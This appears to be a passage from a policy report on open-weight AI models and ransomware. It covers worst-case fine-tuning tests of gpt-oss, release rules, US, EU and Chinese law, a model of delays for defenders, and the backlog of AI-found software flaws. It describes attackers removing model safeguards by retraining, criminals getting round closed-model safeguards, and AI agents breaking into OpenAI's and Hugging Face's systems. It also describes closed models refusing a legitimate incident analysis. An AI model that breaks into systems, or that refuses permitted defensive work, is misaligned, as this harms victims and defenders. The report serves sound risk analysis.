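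Claims about how well safeguards resist modification are hard to compare because researchers measure resistance differently, in steps, tokens, computing power or effort. Most have tested only one kind of modification, and a safeguard that withstands one kind may fail against another. Once the weights are public, anyone can keep looking for a method that works.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

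If some attackers can undo any safeguard, a developer needs to know how much harm the model could do without safeguards. OpenAI tried to measure this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Other developers had usually reported how often an open-weight model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues argued that this was the wrong measure, because determined attackers would use a modified version of the model.

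They therefore trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. They imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise and up to several million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. For hacking, they trained the model on 264 puzzles from security competitions. They then tested it on harder puzzles written for professionals and on five cyber ranges, four of which were easy.

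For hacking, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with the closed model o3. For biology, it also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

No version of gpt-oss beat o3 on any cyber test. Every model scored 0% on the cyber ranges unless it received hints. The special training raised the score on professional puzzles slightly, but within the margin of error, and no other method the team tried added more than four percentage points. By extrapolation, gpt-oss would have needed 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of them. That might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but so many attempts on a live network would probably expose the attacker.

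Most of the failures had little to do with security. The model wasted time on slow commands, had trouble using its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. More training on security puzzles did not fix these problems.

OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add little risk, and the findings contributed to its decision to go ahead. Wallace and colleagues warned that their training material was limited and their agent software was simple, and that improving either might have revealed more ability. They also had not retrained the rival open-weight models, so they underestimated those models' worst-case abilities.

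A later evaluation by CAISI supplies part of the missing comparison for hacking:

| Model | Cybench | CVE-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 73.5% | 65.6% |
| gpt-oss | 49.5% | 42.2% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 40.0% | 50.5% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 35.5% | 36.0% |

Gpt-oss did better on both sets of tasks than DeepSeek R1-0528, one of the open-weight models OpenAI had used for comparison in biology. OpenAI may therefore have made open-weight models somewhat better at hacking, but its study was not designed to detect this. Any such improvement probably mattered little at the time, since even o3 could not complete an easy range without help.

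The comparison went out of date within a year, when Kimi K3 completed a whole cyber range. OpenAI's conclusion was reasonable for gpt-oss but is no longer a guide to the risk from open-weight models.

The explanation for gpt-oss's failures has held up better. If an agent's hacking is limited mainly by poor planning and a tendency to give up, developers will improve its hacking whenever they make agents more reliable for ordinary customers. This fits Moonshot's results, since the model it released was better at exploits than Kimi K3 even without the security material. Filtering out that material cannot remove persistence or good planning, which every developer would want to keep.

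Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported a test of this kind before release. Moonshot's comparison with an unfiltered version is narrower, because it doesn't cover what an attacker could do by training the published version further.

### Deciding which attacker to test for

A worst-case test depends on what the developer assumes about the attacker. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often leave these assumptions unstated or change them between tests. Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker before testing, using six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Medical researchers similarly commit to a method of analysis before a trial, which makes it harder to choose a convenient one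 after seeing the results.

A test for ransomware risk would assume a different attacker. OpenAI assumed one with machine-learning expertise and a large computing budget. A typical ransomware affiliate knows networks well and can rent infrastructure, but may know little about training models. To measure the risk from affiliates, a developer could give experienced intruders a test network and compare how fast they get through it with and without the model. Puzzles and cyber-range runs in which the model works alone are cheaper to repeat, but they do not measure how much it speeds up a human intruder.

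With open weights, a novice can use a version that an expert has already modified. A developer testing whether its safeguards will last should therefore assume an attacker as skilled as the most skilled person likely to publish a modified copy, even if it is mainly worried about novices.

Even with a good profile, a failed attack also does not prove that a model is safe. Zhang cites David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the Canadian research institute Mila, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang considers profiling most urgent for open-weight developers, because they cannot reverse a release.

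### Releasing in stages

A developer can get some warning by offering a model through its own service before publishing the weights. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a planned gap of 11 days each time. AISI and CAISI published their results for Kimi K3 four days before the weights were due. AISI's results for K3.1 Pro came out about a month after the planned release date, too late to influence the release. Eleven days is long enough for a few runs on a cyber range, but probably too short to retrain a model of this size, test the worst case and change the safeguards.

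Casper and colleagues also describe technical compromises between open and closed release. The developer could keep part of the model on its own servers, but users would face delays and attackers might reconstruct the missing part. It could tie the model to approved hardware, which would be expensive and practical only for niche uses. Or it could publish an encrypted model that works only with the developer's help, but current methods handle models with tens of millions of parameters, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Under any of these arrangements, users would lose the ability to run the whole model independently, which is one of the main reasons to want open weights.

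Other problems on the list arise after publication, including how to recognise a modified copy of a model. Developers can build an identifying mark into the weights, and researchers have methods for working out which model another came from. Investigators who seize a gang's server could use these to learn which model the gang was running. Both methods generally require access to the model itself, so they would have been little help in the JadePuffer and 3AM cases.

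## Rules on releasing the weights of dangerous models

Anyone with the right skills can strip the safeguards from published weights, so a developer or government can fully control who uses a model only before its weights are published. As of December 2026, no law in force in the European Union or the United States requires developers to keep a model's weights private if its hacking ability exceeds a set level. Existing laws mostly require large developers to assess risks and publish their findings. Stricter proposals exist, but the strongest open-weight models come from China, and a Western ban would not stop Chinese companies from publishing them.

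### Government testing before release

A government agency can test a finished model before the public gets it. The agency can use the results to warn defenders and help a regulator decide when to step in, but testing alone prevents nothing. Timing matters more for open weights, because the developer of a closed model can still add safeguards if the results come after release.

The Trump administration created a testing scheme under a June 2026 executive order, which did not compel companies to share information about their models (Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), companies can submit a model for a 30-day review, during which they limit their own employees' access and log who uses it. The scheme covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either.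 It excludes open models, whose release nobody can reverse. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that in August officials told the industry they might extend the scheme to open models.

Even a voluntary scheme can delay the release of a closed model. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request, and got clearance for a broad launch in July. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants a standards body to test models before release. Jack Clark explains in *Import AI 465* that developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and that the law could require this once the tests had proved reliable.

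Testing takes developers' time and requires skilled government staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised one plan for compulsory tests by CAISI, the US testing agency, because CAISI could not block a release and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Under such a plan, an understaffed agency would delay releases without learning much. Open-weight models need more testing than closed ones because testers also have to find out what a model can do after someone retrains it.

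### A capability threshold

A regulator could forbid developers to publish any model that reaches a set level in such tests, for example by taking over a protected cyber range without help. If every leading developer obeyed, this would do more than any other option to keep a new ability away from ransomware gangs. But hacking and programming skills overlap so much that the rule would probably also block the best open models for writing software, which are the ones businesses most want to use.

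Chance would affect the results near the threshold. If the rule barred any model that took over the range at least once in ten runs, a model with a true success rate of 5% would pass about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and one with a rate of 10% would pass about 35% of the time. Regulators could demand more runs, but a developer might then dispute the choice of range.

The effects of releasing a model's weights depend on more than its capability. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, argues that two equally capable models can deserve different treatment if attackers can already get a substitute for one of them. A fixed capability threshold would need revising as substitutes became available.

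Many laws instead use the amount of computing that went into training, because a developer can calculate it without running any tests. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, warns that this measure can catch inefficient, harmless models and miss efficient, dangerous ones. Kimi K3, which took over a whole test network, may be one of the models it misses. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token of text. With 104 billion active parameters, Kimi K3 would reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the original FRONTIER bill in Congress, only after about 160 trillion tokens. That is far more text than developers of open models have usually reported using. Later training adds to the total, but Kimi K3 could still fall below the threshold.

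American developers could also challenge a ban in court. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US constitution, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

### Staged release and vetted access

In a staged release, the developer gives defenders or testers a model first and publishes the weights later. Commey lists the time between announcement and full publication of the weights for five models. It was 264 days for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and 11 days for Kimi K3. The weights of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss came out on the day the models were announced.

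Delaying the release of a model's weights protects networks only if defenders use the time to fix them. During Moonshot's 11-day delay, anyone, including criminals, could use Kimi K3 through its hosted service, so defenders got no head start. Commey suggests tying publication of the weights to milestones, such as tested patches and the number of systems that have received them. A developer loses business while it waits, and defenders outside the group chosen for early access may wait as long as attackers.

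The developer could also restrict a model to vetted users indefinitely, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Vetting works best when the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can then close accounts. If approved users receive copies of the weights, a single leak defeats the restriction. If each of 500 recipients has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 39% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰).

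De Gregorio proposes a compromise in which most of a model is open but the parts most useful for attacks require a licence or an identity check. He acknowledges that this is technically hard, and nobody has shown how to separate those parts from ordinary programming skill. Vetting also takes time, and somebody has to decide who counts as a defender. A large bank will find it much easier to get approval than a volunteer who maintains widely used software.

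### Developer liability

Lawmakers could make developers pay when a carelessly released model contributes to harm. Commey points out that without such a rule, a developer can gain customers and influence from an open release while other people suffer the harm from its misuse. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

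A ransomware victim would find it hard to win damages from a model's developer under such a law. The victim would have to prove which model the gang used and that its developer had been careless. In three of the five best-documented cases, investigators have not publicly identified the model. Damages would also be harder to collect from a company in Beijing, so liability would fall mostly on Western developers.

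De Gregorio objects that broad liability favours closed models, because developers of open ones cannot see or control what other people do with them. His example is SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harms. The governor vetoed it in 2024. One answer is a safe harbour, a rule that shields developers from some lawsuits if they test a model properly and disclose its risks. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes one for American open-weight developers. A safe harbour would reward good testing, but if the tests missed a danger, a developer could publish a dangerous model at little legal risk.

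### Duties on hosts and distributors

Regulators can regulate companies that run open models for customers even when they cannot regulate the developer. They could require any host offering a model above a set capability to check customers' identities, watch for attacks and close the accounts responsible. Criminals would then face more risk when using a hosted service, which is the cheapest way to use a very large open model.

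In 2025, the Trump administration considered a draft order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The order was meant to protect the hosts' customers from the models, but a rule against ransomware would have to protect other people from customers who use the models for attacks.

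Cloud companies that rent out machines could have lighter duties. Kimi K3's weights alone fill the memory of 20 common accelerators, and few individuals need that many, so an identity check on rentals of that size would inconvenience few people. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risk after a model's weights are published if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Hardware looks like one such chokepoint, at least until smaller models can do the same work.

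Sites that distribute weights could remove dangerous models or versions that don't refuse harmful requests. This would mostly stop casual users, because private copies would keep circulating. All of these duties would reduce customers' privacy somewhat, and small hosts would struggle to pay for monitoring. Criminals could also move to a host in a country without such rules, but I would not dismiss the duties for that reason, because each move takes time and may leave records.

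### Measures against distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers of closed models can look for accounts that collect answers in bulk, and governments can help them share evidence or punish the companies responsible. If these measures worked, open models would fall further behind and defenders would have longer to prepare for each new ability.

Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026) reported that the White House promised in an April 2026 memo to share more information and help with detection. In July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) notes that the accusation could let the administration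 act against Chinese companies while still supporting open weights in general.

Distilling Fable may not explain much of Kimi K3's ability. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 for a time in June, so the public had been able to use it for only about 18 days when Kimi K3 launched on 16 July. If Moonshot copied it, the copying probably improved a model that was already nearly finished. Moonshot could also have copied older models. Stricter controls might add months to the lag between closed and open models, but nobody has published a good estimate. They would also burden legitimate researchers and businesses whose heavy use of a model looks like distillation.

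### What European and state law requires

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer, European or foreign, that makes a model available in the EU. De Gregorio notes that uploading it to Hugging Face is enough. Developers of general-purpose models must document them. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and protect it against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Kimi K3 would reach that threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, so it is much more likely to exceed it than an American threshold of 10²⁶.

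A voluntary code of practice, finalized in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. It includes hacking among the risks they must assess, and signatories commit to releasing a model only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. This is the closest thing to a capability threshold in current Western law, but each developer largely sets its own threshold.

The Act exempts free and open-source models from some duties, unless they pose systemic risk. De Gregorio, writing before the final code, found the exemption ambiguous. On a strict reading, a developer would have to publish its training data to qualify, and most open-weight models would not. On a loose reading, publishing the weights could be enough, and some risky models might escape scrutiny. The ambiguity matters less for the models that could drive a ransomware wave, because a model with systemic risk loses the exemption on either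 reading. A harder problem is that much of the code is written for developers who keep control of their models, and a developer cannot monitor a model that criminals run privately.

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a federal draft that closely follows the state laws. Under the draft, large developers would have to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and secure their weights, as well as a report on each new model by the time they deploy it. The state laws thus require developers to explain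 a release but do not forbid them to publish the weights of a model that can break into networks.

California may go further. In December, lawmakers there introduced bills on independent oversight of frontier developers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

### The federal proposals

Three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress or in draft in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

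| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Main approach | Likely effect on open weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised by Rep. Lori Trahan; the July version went to House committees | Licensed private assessors, no binding federal safety standards | Disclosure, and an emergency power to stop publication |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Sen. Adam Schiff | Approval before release | If it covers open models, no publication without a licence |
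| SAFE AI Act | Bipartisan House discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards | The government could block publication after its own tests |

The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists releasing a model's weights among the changes that can require a new risk assessment. A company that first offered a model through its own service and later published the weights might have to report on it twice. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Violating an order could cost a developer $10 million per day. An order could stop a planned release of weights, but it could not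 recall copies that people had already downloaded.

That version defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A ransomware wave could do more harm without meeting this definition. At the average recovery cost that Sophos found, $1.7 million, 2,000 attacks would cost their victims $3.4 billion, but each attack would fall far below the $1 billion threshold. A rule meant to prevent a wave would have to be based on total harm across incidents.

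The MONITOR Act's licensing system would suit open weights in one respect, because approval would come before release, which cannot be reversed. But if the regulator made a licence depend on customer monitoring or the ability to withdraw a model, no open-weight model could qualify, and the requirement would effectively ban open-weight releases.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes civil penalties and targeted emergency powers. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This might not help ransomware victims, since a gang intends the attack. Most of the measures would start only after 18 months, so if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would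 begin in mid-2028. Britain's NCSC expects open-weight models to match the best closed models of December 2026 before then.

The U.S. Congress' earlier *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) defined deployment to include releasing an open-source system, which leaves less room for argument about whether publishing weights counts as deployment.

Sponsors will have to reintroduce any of these bills that has not passed by the time the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027. The bills will also compete with drafts that take the opposite approach to state laws. Newsweek reports that one of these, the Great American AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would override state laws on AI development for three years.

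### Chinese models and the problem of jurisdiction

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that the most capable open-weight models in September 2026 included GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, all Chinese. If only the US banned the publication of dangerous weights, gangs would lose little, because they could download a Chinese model. American companies that wanted an open model from an American developer would lose more. The EU can claim authority over a Chinese model that is available in Europe, but withdrawing it from the European market would not delete copies people have already downloaded.

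The US could also restrict the use of Chinese models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) lists options officials had considered, including the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would effectively cut off American access to a company's products without a licence. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions on Chinese open-weight models* reports a US preference for banning particular models. After protests from Silicon Valley, the administration turned to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Restrictions on use would do little against ransomware, because criminals would ignore them.

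Closed models are much easier to control than open ones. Martin reports that in June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to switch the model off for everyone. No such order could have switched off an open model. The order's effect was also temporary, because within six months Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on AISI's test networks. Foreign nationals could use that model freely.

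Only China's government could readily stop Chinese companies from publishing model weights, and it has reasons to hesitate. Open models spread Chinese technology abroad, and Xi Jinping called for more openness and open source in a July 2026 speech. But Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi also called for "security and controllability" in that speech, and concludes that China has not decided how to balance the two. Commey explains that China's current rules on generative AI mainly cover services offered to the public there. They require security assessments of some services but give the authorities no way to recall weights that people hold abroad. American chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a company from publishing a finished one.

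An agreement between the US and China would be easier to check than most arms-control treaties, because a company cannot publish weights in secret. Agreeing on the threshold would be harder. American closed-model companies would gain from limits on their cheapest rivals, and China would want something in return. But criminals can attack networks in both countries, so both have an interest in keeping the most dangerous models closed. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments could use the dialogue to discuss a threshold, but it falls far short of a joint ban.

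Hedlin wants the US to make safer open-weight models a national priority instead. This would give lawful users an alternative to Chinese models, but it would do little about ransomware, because gangs would choose whichever model helped them most.

### When withholding a model delays defenders more than attackers

A developer that withholds a model's weights to delay attackers also delays defenders. Commey's model compares these delays across three groups. Sophisticated attackers can look for a substitute by stealing weights, distilling a closed model, buying access through middlemen or downloading a foreign model. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders, who include many small organisations and volunteer software maintainers, often lack the attackers' alternatives.

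In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 per year and defenders at a rate of 0.70. The average wait is one divided by the rate, or about 1.05 years for attackers and 1.43 years for defenders.

If the developer withholds the model, an attacker's chance of having found a substitute after *t* years is 1 − exp(−*at*). Publication would make that chance 100%. It therefore adds

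*q* × exp(−*at*)

to the attacker's expected capability at that time, where *q* is the model's usefulness to the attacker. The same formula with *d* gives the gain for defenders. With equal usefulness and the baseline rates, publication adds 39 percentage points to the attackers' chance of access after one year and 50 points to the defenders'.

The main result is that withholding delays defenders more than sophisticated attackers exactly when *a* is greater than *d*. If *a* is 0.2 and *d* is 1.5, the comparison reverses, and publication adds 82 points for attackers but only 22 for defenders. A large difference in usefulness can also reverse it.

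Even with this result, a developer may have reason to withhold a model when attackers are faster, because opportunistic attackers may have almost no chance of finding a substitute and would get nearly the full benefit of publication. In ransomware, established gangs are mostly sophisticated attackers, and novices are mostly opportunistic ones. Novices cannot yet run the largest models themselves, which reduces the immediate harm from publication, but criminal services could soon run the models for them.

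Commey also calculates how often a head start for defenders would work. If chosen defenders finish protecting their systems at a rate of *m* per year, the chance that they do so before attackers find a substitute and before a public release *w* years later is

*m*/(*m* + *a*) × (1 − exp(−(*m* + *a*)*w*)).

| Head start | Baseline (*m* = 2.5, *a* = 0.95) | Slow defenders, fast attackers (*m* = 0.5, *a* = 4) |
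| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 days | 7% | 1% |
| 30 days | 18% | 3% |
| 6 months | 60% | 10% |
| 1 year | 70% | 11% |

On these assumptions, a 30-day review would rarely give defenders enough time, and even an unlimited delay would succeed only one time in nine if attackers were much faster.

Commey compared whole policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions about misuse, benefits, defence and irreversible harm. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, giving defenders a head start before publication in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend on the ranges chosen for the assumptions. Widening the ranges raised the share for permanent control to 32.3%, and narrowing them lowered it to 7.7%. Permanent control was best in 2.5% of combinations where opportunistic misuse was least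 harmful, compared with 38.2% where it was most harmful.

Nobody has measured *a* or *d* for ransomware. Some evidence suggests that *a* is high. Criminals already use stolen accounts and get around the safeguards of closed models, which a hospital's security team would not do. Those safeguards can also block defenders. When Hugging Face was investigating a break-in during July 2026, closed models refused to analyse the attacker's commands, so its team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

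But the organisations most exposed to a wave, such as dental practices and small councils, are unlikely to run a frontier model even if they can download it freely. They benefit only when a software maker or security company uses the model to protect them. Commey found that immediate publication beats a head start for defenders only if defenders who receive the weights at the same time as attackers put the model to use sooner. A gang can rent machines in a day, while a small council may take months to install a patch. For ransomware, I therefore find the case for a head start stronger, as long as the developer uses the time to get fixes installed.

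### The case for open release

The most common argument for open weights is competition. US companies increasingly use Chinese open models because they are cheap and nearly as good as American ones, Axios reports. Commey cites Meta's claim that developers could run its largest Llama 3.1 model for about half the price of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Many technology companies signed a letter supporting open weights in July 2026. The Decoder notes that most of them had a commercial interest in open models, though closed developers have an equally obvious interest in restrictions. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, writes that Anthropic has never sought a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". A narrow rule would preserve much of the competition because models below the threshold would stay open, but the models with the most commercial value will often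 be above it.

Independent researchers need a model's weights to study how it works, test its safeguards and check its developer's claims. Much of the research on safeguards that survive retraining depends on this access. Developers could give vetted researchers copies under secure conditions, but they might refuse their critics. Having a public body choose the researchers would solve most of that problem, but it would probably still exclude students and amateurs who find flaws but have no official standing.

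Some hospitals, law firms and security teams cannot send sensitive records to another company. They can run smaller open models for many tasks, and developers of closed models could install their models inside a customer's secure systems. These options work for a large hospital with money and staff, but a small clinic may have to choose between a weaker model and an outside provider.

The argument about dependence is the hardest to answer. When the June export order led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, customers who had done nothing wrong lost both. An organisation with its own copy of an open model does not risk losing access because of a developer's decision, a government order or a sudden price rise. Contracts can guarantee notice of commercial changes, but they cannot override an export order. The best a release rule can do is leave older and less dangerous models open, so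 that people who lose access to a closed model have an alternative.

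## Defences and ransom policies that work after release

Nobody can recall a model's weights after publication, but defenders can still fix software flaws before criminals get an open model that can exploit them. Governments can also make ransomware less profitable. In 2026 Anthropic and its partners used closed models to find flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. By November, maintainers of open-source software had fixed about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Britain only announced a ban on ransom payments by public bodies in December, so nobody has been able to measure its effect.

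### The months before open models catch up

The lag between closed and open-weight models helps defenders if they can use the strongest closed models and finish their repairs before criminals can download something similar. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, through Project Glasswing. The open-weight GLM-5.3, which could also build sophisticated exploits on its own, came out in August, so the first partners had a head start of about four months.

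After someone finds a software flaw, a person usually checks that it is real and tells the maintainers, who write, test and release a fix. The fix protects each organisation that runs the software only once that organisation has installed it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the industry's convention of keeping a flaw secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a fix comes out if that is sooner. If a defender finds a flaw two months into the head start and the maintainers need the full 90 days, the fix comes out at month five. That is too late if open models catch up in four months. If they take seven months, organisations have two months to install the fix.

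Brockman, OpenAI's president, argues in *The Defender's Window* that organisations can make good use of their head start if they act at once. AI makes it easier for attackers to find old weaknesses, such as buried bugs and forgotten permissions, but system owners can look for them first and use a model to help fix them. Brockman also thinks defenders could keep their advantage after the head start ends, because OpenAI is training models to write more secure code and models can help prove mathematically that software is secure.

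His example is a personal website, where a publicly available model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. Repair can be fast when one person owns a simple site and can approve every change, but a hospital with old equipment and a dozen suppliers first has to check whether a change will break something.

The essay followed an incident in which AI agents broke into OpenAI's research systems and then Hugging Face's production systems. Brockman admits that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* adds that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed this risk. Such underestimation weakens any plan that relies on a head start, because a company that misjudges its own models will also misjudge how much warning defenders need. OpenAI's *The defender’s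 window is closing* warns that agents can already run long attacks using open-weight models.

### What early access achieved

In the first month, Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high-severity or critical. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 rated high-severity or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

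Anthropic announced in June 2026 that about 150 more organisations would join Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*). By October, it had merged Glasswing with its scheme for vetted security professionals and created three levels of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers $1 billion of subsidised access over six months to defenders with less money, such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. A small council with subsidised access still needs someone to act on what the model finds.

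Outsiders can check very little of this. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that only Anthropic's work on open-source software is measurable from outside, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix their own products without announcing how they found the flaws. Schneier's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* complained about the missing details and how few flaws had been patched. Anthropic has partly addressed this with a public ledger that contains a digital fingerprint of each finding. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can check them against the fingerprint.

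### Repair is slower than discovery

The open-source figures show where the work piles up. Openwall (2026) recorded Anthropic's public count in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the same count for November:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws with a released fix | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

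The share of reported flaws with a fix doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers fixed about 23 flaws a week, while Anthropic reported about 149. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. This estimate is probably too high, because some of the reports are mistaken, Anthropic may have missed some fixes, and maintainers had hardly had time to address October's reports.

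Pesoli and colleagues explain the backlog with a simple account of costs. The cost of each real flaw that maintainers accept is

(*G* + *V* + *R* + *T*) / (*N* × *p*)

where *G* is the cost of generating possible flaws, *V* of checking them, *R* of preparing fixes and tests, and *T* of the maintainers' own review and release work. *N* is the number of possible flaws and *p* the share that are real. AI has cut *G* dramatically, but much of the rest is still skilled human time. In an early test on Firefox, Anthropic submitted 112 reports and Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities, about one in five. If an expert needed between half an hour and two hours per report, at $100–250 an hour, checking alone would cost $255–2,545 per accepted flaw. Free computing would not change that figure.

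Mozilla handled the later flood of bug reports because it already had systems for reproducing bugs, removing duplicates, testing fixes and shipping them. It fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, and some of them asked Anthropic to slow down.

Anthropic's reviewers could not keep up either. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. Projects that opt in to the new service receive reports that no human has checked. In its description of *OSS Scanner*, Anthropic recommends the service only for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

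Skipping the check leaves maintainers to do it. Outside security firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real. But the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). They rated six as low severity and had not yet assessed nine. Curl is a single, heavily inspected project, so other projects may reject a smaller share.

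VulnCheck calls Glasswing's record a "staggering failure" and counts 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September, while Anthropic counts 629. Cornelißen explains that VulnCheck counts ledger entries whose status is "fixed", whereas Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Anthropic's number is the better measure of how many flaws have been fixed. Neither company is neutral, since VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities and Anthropic sells the models.

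Projects repair more flaws when reports come with fixes. OpenAI's open-source programme, run with the security company Trail of Bits, has produced 661 tested fixes for 1,885 issues, and maintainers have accepted 458. That is 24% of the issues, about twice Anthropic's share. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI worked with 65 projects to Anthropic's 680 and counts fixes that maintainers have accepted rather than released. Still, providing a fix saves maintainers some of the work.

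It is also uncertain how much of this work affects ransomware. VulnCheck found evidence that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign of hype. Pesoli and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers had exploited only about 1% of all flaws published in 2025 by the end of that year. At that rate, there would be about an 18% chance of two or fewer exploited flaws among 442. The flaws Anthropic finds may therefore be about as useful to criminals as any others.

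### Installing fixes before criminals use them

A released fix protects only those who install it. It endangers everyone else, because anyone can work out the flaw from the fix, as GLM-5.3 did in Epoch AI's browser experiment. The more flaws defenders fix during their head start, the more of these clues they publish.

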